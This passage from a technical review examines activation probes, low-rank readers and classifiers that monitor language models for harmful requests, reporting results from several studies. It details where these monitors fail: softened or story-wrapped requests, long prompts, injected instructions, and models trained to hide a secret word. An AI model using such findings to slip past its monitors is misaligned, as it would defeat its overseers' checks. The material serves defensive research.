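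The pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusals by 4 to 10 points, and those with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most 3 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. But nearly all the strongly coupled readers are variations on the same few methods, so the 38 results are far from independent.

Latent Guard gave different results at the end of the instruction and just before the reply on a harmless prompt that asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply but not at the end of the instruction, so the flag reflected the refusal. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction but not before the reply, a flag triggered by the word "murder".

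### Where activations added something

The probes did outperform sentence-embedding classifiers on harmful requests with a persuasive framing, such as a question about fabricating invoices presented as fraud prevention. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe's AUROC on framed requests was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. Averaging over all reworded prompts hides this difference. Training a classifier on embeddings and activations together, as in conditional probing, could show whether the probe's advantage on framed requests would improve a text monitor overall.

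The other exception concerns harmless prompts that sound alarming. When the researchers set the threshold using only these prompts as the harmless examples, the linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusals did. The nonlinear embedding classifier caught only 3.4 points more than refusals did, and Llama Guard 3 only 3.1. Similar harmless prompts in the training data helped the probes. The embedding classifiers trained on the same examples but did not learn to distinguish such prompts from harmful ones, so the activations must have made the distinction easier to learn.

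But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless questions in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused 4%. For example, the probe on Qwen3-8B began to flag a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science inside a fictitious system upgrade. The probe had learned not to flag text just for violent words, but it still flagged unusual framing. A developer whose users rarely write such wrappers might accept this, but many of the false alarms would then come from formats that attackers favour.

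### Requests that both the model and the monitor miss

A monitor is most useful on harmful requests that the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write versions that made the same request more or less bluntly. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect ones. (Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.)

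For the indirect versions, a linear probe with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 67% of the requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. An attention probe that read the whole prompt caught 71% and 22%. Four text monitors also caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4.

Karne measured how far each request's activations at the end of the instruction lay along a harmfulness direction. For the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the softer wording lowered this harm score by 3.8 standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harm score stays high. Softer wording reduces both refusal and the harm score, which may explain why a probe that relies on that score tends to miss the same requests as the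 model.

Karne's rewritten requests may be less clearly harmful on their own because they only imply their aim. But the model still gave the harmful help in most cases. For 86% of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

### Explanations for a tie with text

A tie between a probe and a text baseline doesn't show that the backbone lacks a concept of harm, because many standard tests are too easy. When Mishra and colleagues tested on prompts from the same sources as the training data, the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 and TF-IDF had 0.96 to 0.98, so neither had much room to improve. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxicity and jailbreaks. On sentiment, where word order and negation matter more, TF-IDF reached 0.83 and a method that reads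 activations reached 0.97.

Another explanation for the tie on the reworded prompts is that both classifiers, with AUROCs of only about 0.81, failed to use some of the evidence in the text. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a prompt and a written definition of harm and returns a probability. Jev had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the matched false-alarm rate. The 15 backbones might also have had enough information to do better, but the researchers compared the probes with the models' refusals rather than with their answers to a direct question about harm.

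Better training data can greatly improve a probe without changing the backbone. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to find malicious instructions hidden in the documents and tool results that an AI agent reads. They expanded the training data with the same conversations without the attack and with harmless text formatted like an attack. In applications seen in training, this lowered the false alarm rate on conversations without attacks from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. The rate on the harmless look-alikes fell from over 90% to 3–16%. Since the backbone did not change, its activations must already have contained the features that the original probes did not use.

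In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Mishra and colleagues tested whether probes trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts could separate harmful from legitimate requests about the same material. They report that the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.69. With such training data, the low scores could be due to the probes relying on topic.

Better training data also improves text classifiers, so a probe's improvement does not by itself show that the backbone contains the judgment. Kale and Vishwanath's examples also improved a text-only filter. Karne fine-tuned a text monitor on harmful and harmless requests that varied in bluntness, which raised the share it caught of the harmful requests that the model answered from 24% to 89%. A probe shows that the backbone contributes something only if it still outperforms a text baseline trained on the same improved data.

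The probes may also have read the wrong part of the activations. Mishra and colleagues tested only two token positions, and McKenzie and colleagues had found that last-token probes consistently did badly on their task. All 38 probes could have missed a judgment spread over several tokens. Karne's attention probe, which could use every token, did no better than the last-token probe on answered requests, but it was trained on only 3,000 prompts from another dataset.

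Another possible explanation is that the model judges whether a prompt is safe only when asked to. When asked, it can use its later layers to compare the request with what it has learned about harm. When it is answering the request instead, it may never make that comparison, so a linear probe would have no result to detect. This would explain why Wang and colleagues' probes did poorly while the models answered well, although the probes' biased training data could also explain the gap.

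Missing concepts probably don't explain these ties, because the benchmarks mostly contain familiar harms such as fraud, weapons and abuse, which are common in pretraining data. The lending fraud is a better test. A developer could ask the backbone whether the polite message is a scam, with and without an explanation of the identity wallet, and include honest requests to check that it doesn't always answer yes. If the backbone recognises the scam without the explanation but the probe does no better than a text baseline, the developer should try better training data or another reading position. If the backbone succeeds only with the explanation, it probably lacks facts about the wallet. If it fails both times, it may not represent the distinction.

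## Low-rank readers and access to the original activations

A linear probe on a backbone's activations may miss a scam that the backbone can identify when prompted with a question about it. A developer can then train a larger reader, which prompts the backbone with a question and also learns from labelled examples. Such readers can detect things a linear probe can't, but they can also compute a distinction that the backbone never made while processing the message.

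### How a low-rank reader works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training small matrices alongside its original weights, which stay fixed. Where a layer would multiply its input h by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

(W + (α/R)BA)h.

The matrix A has R rows and B has R columns, where R is the adapter's rank. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

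At rank 1, A is a single list of weights, so Ah is one number. B is a direction that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that number. A rank-1 adapter therefore works like a linear probe whose score later layers can use.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for W has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072. Adapting three such matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 1 requires 786,432, about 190 times as many as the 4,097 in a linear probe.

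It also matters when the adapter is active. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, switched it on only after the exchange they wanted to monitor. Their adapted layers compute

(W + m(α/R)BA)h,

with m = 0 for every token of the exchange and m = 1 from a special marker token onwards. A question in plain words follows the marker, and the reader answers yes or no. While answering, it can use the activations that the exchange left behind, but it cannot change them.

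An adapter can also be active while the model reads the exchange. It then changes the activations at the exchange's own tokens, so the reader uses activations that training has altered to suit the task. The developer would usually have to run the exchange through the model a second time, because an adapter active while the model was answering could change the answer.

Both designs have more capacity than a linear probe to create the distinction they report. In the earlier example of the two banks, a linear probe failed because no number in the activations encoded whether the sender and the link matched. An adapter that is active while the model reads the message can make a layer compare the banks and store the result. An adapter that switches on afterwards doesn't change the message's activations, but it can look up both banks and compare them while processing the monitoring question. It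 can also use what the backbone learned in pretraining, since all the original layers are still running.

### The original run and its re-readings

One argument for reading a model's activations is that they come from the computation that produced its behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues measured the value of access to these original activations, using rank-1 adapters that switched on after the exchange.

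They first checked that their reader could use information found only in the activations. They added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token, two thirds of the way through the layers, and chose its sign at random. The sign could not be inferred from the text, but the reader learned to report it. This shows that the reader can learn to detect a direction from many labeled examples, though a natural feature may be harder to find than an artificial one.

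In the main experiment, models read forum posts and judged whether the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint from the user about the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The reader had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

They trained one reader on the original exchange and three more on altered re-readings of it by the same model:

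- In the paraphrased version, another language model had reworded the post.
- In the serialised version, the wording was the same, but the whole exchange stood inside a single user message, with tags to mark who had written what.
- In the third version, the exchange was identical but followed a system prompt explaining that it was a replay.

All four readers had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The researchers compared them with two simpler methods. One put the monitoring question to the model without any training. The other used the answer margin from the original run,

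log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer).

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55%, the margin is about −0.2, and the hint may well have changed its answer. At 99%, the margin is about −4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
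|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reader, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Reader, serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reader, system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reader, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The reader on the original run did best for every model, but it beat the best re-reading by only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the confidence interval for this difference included zero. For Qwen3-14B, raising the rank to 2, 4 or 8 slightly improved all the readers and left the differences between them about the same.

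Paraphrasing reduced performance more, by 0.07 to 0.10, partly because it changed the model's behaviour. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, the model's answer without the hint was different for the reworded post, so the reader using the paraphrase had evidence about a run with a different outcome.

When Oldfield and colleagues tested the methods on these unstable cases alone, using the original wording, every method did worse. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the stable cases. The reader on the original run still did best in all four models, often by a wider margin than before, so its advantage can't come only from detecting how confident the model was in its answer.

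The results were less uniform in a second task, where a model decided whether to accept a proposed code change and an injected note told it to accept. For Qwen3-14B, the reader on the original run scored 0.94, the best re-reading scored 0.93, and the answer margin scored 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer margin (0.82) did at least as well as the reader (0.80), which had less than half as much training data as in the other experiments.

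The same backbone produces the re-readings, so they are not text baselines in the sense used for harm probes. A reader on the serialised exchange can still use the backbone's knowledge and habits. The experiment therefore shows that the exact original context adds little, but not that a reader could do without the backbone. A monitor also does not have to be present during the original run, since readers trained on a replay of the exact tokens through Qwen3-14B did almost as well as readers trained on the live activations.

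These tasks should also favour native access, because the label depends on what one particular model would do. A fraud monitor is less likely to need the original run, since whether a message is fraudulent does not depend on which model reads it.

### Predicting mistakes from another model's activations

A stricter test is to replace the backbone with a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations at the last token of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on the activations of other models that had read the same question. The main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

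On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma-2-9B's activations were slightly better at predicting its factual errors, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting other models' errors. They may simply be more informative about questions in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs that one model would fail usually predicted that the other would too. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.

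On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage over other models' activations. In an extended comparison that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the average gain in AUROC across layers was 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the factual datasets and less consistent on the third. The gain was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which would fit with it coming from the model's attempt to recall the fact. In mathematics, other models' activations predicted errors at least as well as the model's own.

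Even where the gain was clear, the predictions were poor. On the factual dataset TriviaQA, the reported figures imply that the probe on Gemma's own activations averaged an AUROC of about 0.53 on these questions, compared with 0.50 for the best probe on another model. The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any signs of that model's own success in its activations would favor the wrong prediction about Gemma on every question. The gap is still evidence that activations contain information specific to each model, but it overstates how much a monitor would gain from reading a model's own activations instead of another's.

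Much of the signal that models share seems to be familiarity with the subject. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, then trained probes on the activations for a sentence listing them. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that a person's popularity predicts many of a model's errors.

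### The model's verdict on its own answers

A reader with access to the original activations can also learn the wrong property. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their incorrect ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness may learn to detect endorsement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by asking four models whether they believed their own answers. The probes read the activations at the end of the answer, before the model had seen this question.

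This gives four groups of answers, with average activations μ_CE (correct and endorsed), μ_CR (correct and rejected), μ_WE (wrong and endorsed) and μ_WR (wrong and rejected). Lu defined one direction for the model's judgement and one for correctness:

w_judgement = ½[(μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR)]

w_correctness = ½[(μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR)].

Their sum is μ_CE − μ_WR, the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones when the model judges all of them accurately. Only the groups in which the model's judgement conflicts with the answer's correctness can show which part accounts for this separation.

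Lu fitted directions on mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. On the conflicting answers, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. In all eight comparisons, even a direction fitted on correctness labels alone ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected.

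The study covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters, confident judgements, and questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It tested only directions based on class averages, so a more flexible reader might separate correctness from endorsement. The result still supports the idea that probes reveal something the model already represents, which here is the model's judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

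Harm labels could have the same problem. In most training sets for fraud probes, nearly all the labels would match the backbone's own answers if it were prompted to classify the examples. A probe trained on these labels could learn to predict the backbone's answers, and so miss the lending fraud because the backbone would also classify it as legitimate. If the training data also included frauds that the backbone misclassifies, training would favor probes that use other features.

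### Readers that answer in words

Some readers describe activations in words. One method, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation vector into a model while it completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Another, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), fine-tunes a model to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. In principle, someone could ask such a reader about a harm that no probe had been trained to detect.

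*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these readers need the activations. It compared them with a text-only baseline, the same model given the original text and the question, on six common benchmark tasks, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, the baseline 68% and Patchscopes 27%.

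The activations may have served mainly as a copy of the text. When the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, a plain language model that saw only the reconstruction matched LIT on most of the tasks.

They then fine-tuned the monitored model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, so that it knew facts the readers didn't. The monitored model learned these facts, but both kinds of reader scored 0% when asked about them. When the biographies instead used real attributes shuffled among the people, the readers did better at guessing the attributes that usually go with a name than at reporting the ones the monitored model had learned.

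In the reverse experiment, only the reader, not the monitored model, had learned the invented facts. LIT still gave the right answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. The facts were not in the monitored model's activations, so the reader must have supplied them or guessed. Guessing was fairly easy, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes counted as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

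This would be acceptable and even useful for a harm monitor. A reader that had learned about identity wallets could recognise the lending fraud from the backbone's activations, even if the backbone had learned nothing about these wallets, as long as the activations preserved the text. But the reader's success would not show what the backbone represents, and a separate model that read the message directly might do just as well.

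Activation oracles are language models that researchers have fine-tuned to answer a wide range of questions about another model's activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested publicly released oracles on three tasks that paraphrasing the nearby text could not solve. The oracles were at or near chance on all three:

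- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it
- recognising reasoning that justified an answer chosen to please the user without mentioning the user
- identifying what information was missing from a logic puzzle.

In a case study of topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's own pretraining knowledge dominated its answers. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation also run the oracle without activations, to measure how much it can answer without them. They found that oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that someone had subtly steered the model's activations.

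An oracle can also fail to report something that its own activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained low-rank oracles on the activations of these copies. An oracle trained on the unmodified model recovered the secret word in 94% of cases. An oracle trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it in 71%, and one trained on a copy with the same secret recovered it in 35%.

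Linear probes inside the unsuccessful oracles still identified the secret word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter from layers 18 to 23 of an oracle, the probability of the right word rose, so the adapter seems to have blocked the answer in those layers. During training, the secret left a trace in all the activations but did not help answer the training questions, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

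The probes may have identified which fine-tuned copy the activations came from, rather than the word itself. The researchers acknowledge that this could be true of their probes on the copies, and it might also be true of the probes inside the oracles. The effect was also much smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason not to conclude that a concept is absent just because a large reader's output doesn't mention it.

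### How much capacity a safety reader needs

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared readers of different sizes on one safety task. They trained the readers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and tested them on disguised requests and on attacks written by human red-teamers. The monitored model was the largest in a family related to Claude 3 Sonnet.

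A linear probe that averaged activations over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. Two other probes performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. One scored each token, kept a running average that gave each new score half the weight, and used the highest value of that average. The other read the activations after a question about whether the prompt was harmful.

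The researchers also retrained the final layer of the monitored model as a classifier and left its other layers unchanged. This classifier slightly outperformed a separate one that used 25% as much compute as the monitored model, while adding only about 4% by the researchers' illustrative estimate. One of the probes used the same added question, so the question alone does not explain why the retrained layer outperformed that probe.

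Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the final layer, so a reader limited to that layer could already use most of what the larger readers could. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models did worse than fully trained smaller models with similar test scores. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features from the larger backbone helped the partly retrained models generalise. They did not test attacks designed against these readers, which could expose weaknesses that the comparison misses.

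Full fine-tuning gives a reader even more freedom. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared it with low-rank adapters on two models of about 400 million parameters in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained each model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 labelled examples. Full fine-tuning changed 396 million weights, while the rank-16 adapters had 8.1 million.

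When the models trained only on labels with standard learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the adapters. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. But when the researchers tuned the learning rate of both methods for one of the models, the adapters scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so the adapters' smaller size did not limit them on this task.

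Before training, both models scored at chance when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe". The improvement of more than 30 points could mean that the models learned the distinction from the labels, or that they already had useful features but no way to connect them to the two words. A linear probe on the models before training would have helped separate these explanations, but the study does not include one.

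The results on other datasets suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the training data. The trained models flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sounded harmful. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters flagged 2% to 3% of them when asked for a verdict, although it scored no better than the weaker trained models on the original test set.

Training one of the small models to also write a one-sentence reason after each verdict reduced this problem. The version with adapters gained 4 points on the original test set, and its false alarm rate on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote the reasons used for training, so they may have given the small model information that neither its pretraining nor the labels contained.

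### Hidden knowledge or new learning

If a low-rank reader detects a harm that a linear probe misses, the backbone may have represented the harm in a form the probe could not use. The reader may also have learned the distinction from its training labels, or computed it from the text while processing the monitoring question. The reader's accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Neither can the adapter's size, because even a rank-1 adapter uses the computation of the whole backbone.

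Leaving out the activations, as Jakkli and colleagues recommend, is a useful check for a reader that receives activations from another model. It is less useful for an adapter inside the monitored model, because the activations are the adapter's only access to the exchange. For an adapter, the developer can instead compare a version that switches on after the exchange with one that is active throughout. If only the second detects the harm, detection probably depends on changes that the adapter made to the representation. If both detect it, the backbone may still not have represented the harm during the exchange, since the adapter could have identified it afterwards.

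A more direct test would be to train the same reader on two backbones, one of them pretrained on data filtered to remove material about the harm. The developer would give both readers the same labels, starting with a few dozen, and test them on kinds of the harm absent from the labelled examples. If the reader on the unfiltered backbone needs far fewer labels and generalises better, it is using knowledge from pretraining. If both readers improve at the same rate, the improvement probably comes mostly from the labels or general language skills. The developer could run this test for biological threats on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

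The filtered models stayed weak in the removed subject even after fine-tuning on text about it, so a few thousand yes-or-no labels are unlikely to teach an adapter a whole missing subject. The labels could still teach it a narrow rule, for example that a bank never needs to borrow a customer's identity. A reader with that rule would catch the polite version of the lending fraud even if the backbone did not represent the fraud, but it would probably miss the fraudster who poses as a cousin.

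## Monitors in use and harms they were not trained on

Developers usually test a monitor on data that differs from its training data, but the kind of difference matters. Suppose a developer trains a probe on scams in which someone posing as a bank demands a fee. Fee scams from another bank's archive would be a new dataset. A fee scam in polite language, or in the middle of a long document, would be a new wording or format. The lending fraud would be a new kind of harm, because the victim gives up control of an identity. A probe that does well on a new dataset or wording has learned more than the texts it trained on, but could still miss the lending fraud.

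### High-stakes conversations from new sources

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on synthetic messages, yet the best ones had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data from other sources, about as good as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger, prompted models ranked the messages better but needed far more compute.

These tests cover new datasets and some new styles of writing, but they don't clearly cover new kinds of harm, because the synthetic messages came from many domains and the researchers did not leave any type of stakes out of training. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o considers high-stakes.

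The researchers found several weaknesses by testing prompts they wrote by hand. One probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It missed prompts that promoted "responsible money laundering". Its score for a request about harassing people fell when the request followed a question about a trip to Barcelona.

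McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor, and any concept they overlook leaves a blind spot. A broad concept such as "high stakes" could shrink this blind spot. If the backbone represents the risk that the customer will lose a lot of money, a high-stakes probe might flag the lending fraud without being trained on any examples of it. But the probe would probably also flag many honest conversations about mortgages and surgery, so another method would have to pick out the frauds.

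The researchers tested a cascade, in which a probe scores every message and a language model, which takes more compute, scores some of them. They sent the language model the messages with probe scores closest to the median and averaged the two scores. A cascade that used a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the messages did as well as the same model running on all of them.

A cascade can miss an unfamiliar harm that its language model would have detected, and its average performance doesn't show this. If the probe confidently scores the lending fraud as harmless, the cascade never passes it to the language model.

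### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests of probes that screen prompts for cyberattack requests. The Google DeepMind researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

These are the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classified the same prompts:

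| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
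| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts because it dilutes the request. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe can give the request more weight, but even if each request token counts 150 times as much as a token of code, the request makes up less than 2% of the total weight.

Using the highest score in the prompt avoids dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. The linear probe with a running average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The researchers chose a compromise for further tests, a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

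All the probes used the same backbone, so its activations must have contained enough information to detect most of the long attacks. The 99% failure rate therefore came from how the probe combined the activations, not from a missing concept in the model.

Reworded attacks were harder to detect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short attack into a story containing the same request, and kept only the stories that still produced a harmful response. The selected probe missed 42% of these stories and Flash missed 21%. Flash also flagged more of the harmless security conversations, so a lower threshold for flagging may explain some of its advantage.

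The researchers also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. Because attacks are rare, the weighted error counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

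The findings informed Google's use of probes in Gemini. But every harmful prompt in the main tests was about cyberattacks, so the results cover new prompt lengths, formats and wordings for only one kind of harm.

### A probe combined with a second classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads Claude's activations from every layer while Claude writes its answer. It has to score each token as it appears, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that opening 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful.

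The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then gets little weight. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a lot. On recorded attacks, the resulting probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

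In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier of this kind. The decision on an escalated exchange uses both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate text classifiers.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

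| System | Relative cost | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The researchers ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Some of those 500 may be harmful, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

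The cost figures are more certain than the ranking by vulnerabilities. Attackers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would extend to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the figure for the oldest system.

The attackers could use any wording, so this is a demanding test of new wordings, but all the target questions concerned the weapons the system was trained to detect. If the probe scored an unfamiliar harm no higher than ordinary traffic, it would escalate only about 5.5% of those cases to the second classifier, which was trained on the same kind of harm and might not recognise them either.

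### Leaving out a kind of harm

None of these evaluations left a kind of harm out of the training data to test on it. A direct test would be to train a probe on several harms, such as weapons, hacking and abuse, but not fraud, and then measure how well it separates fraudulent messages from honest messages about banks and money. Researchers would repeat this with each harm left out in turn, and compare each probe with a text baseline trained on the same harms.

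The result would depend on how much the training data left out. A probe trained on fee scams might detect the lending fraud because both involve someone posing as a bank. A probe trained only on weapons and abuse could do so only if the backbone had a much more general feature for harm or deceit. Fomin and colleagues' probes for unsafe behaviour mostly failed to carry over to new subjects, which is some reason for caution.

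### Rules over separately detected concepts

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, try to avoid the need for examples of each harm. They train a detector to recognise 23 simpler elements, such as making a threat, building trust, discussing tax or telling someone to send something. They then write rules that combine these elements. For example, their rule for a scammer posing as a tax authority is

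threat AND taxation.

Their rule for a fake online shop requires personal information, payment tools and an instruction to do something, such as click, buy or send.

For each element, the monitored model revised about 300 short texts while following an instruction to think about that element. The detector, a small recurrent network, learned to recognise the elements from activations recorded as the model wrote. At run time, a rule fires if all its required elements have appeared within a window, which in these experiments was usually the whole conversation.

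The rules were tested on nine kinds of misuse, each with closely related harmless conversations. On Mistral-7B, they had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate close to zero. A classifier trained directly on the kinds of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 7%, which rose to 35% for phishing. The detector learned its elements from English texts, but in Spanish and Mandarin conversations it still caught 86% to 98% of the misuse in four categories.

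This comes closer to a test on unseen harms, because the detector trained only on elements one at a time, never on the misuse conversations. In 54% of the harmful conversations it caught, it found several elements in the same token.

But the researchers knew the nine categories of harm in advance. They chose the elements and rules with those categories in mind, and used 50 conversations from each to set the detector's thresholds. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier. On two collections of ordinary conversations, the false-alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. The higher rate would be far too high for a system that acts on every alarm.

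Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested a tool that creates new elements and rules from a written description of a harm. In tests, it caught 97% of cases involving political risks and an average of 94.5% of those involving hate speech. These results show how quickly a developer can extend the system once someone has described a harm, but not whether the original elements would have covered it.

For the lending fraud, a developer might already have one element for asking someone to hand over access and another for claiming to speak for an institution. The developer could write the rule

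access AND institution

as soon as the first victim reported the scam. In the earlier example, a probe learned the score A + I − 1.5 from labelled frauds. Here the developer supplies the combination and needs no labelled frauds to train it, though some would still help to check the thresholds.

The rule doesn't require urgency or a fee, so it would catch the polite version of the scam, but only if the detector classified lending an identity as handing over access. An element trained on passwords and house keys might not generalise to a wallet that was not in the backbone's training data.

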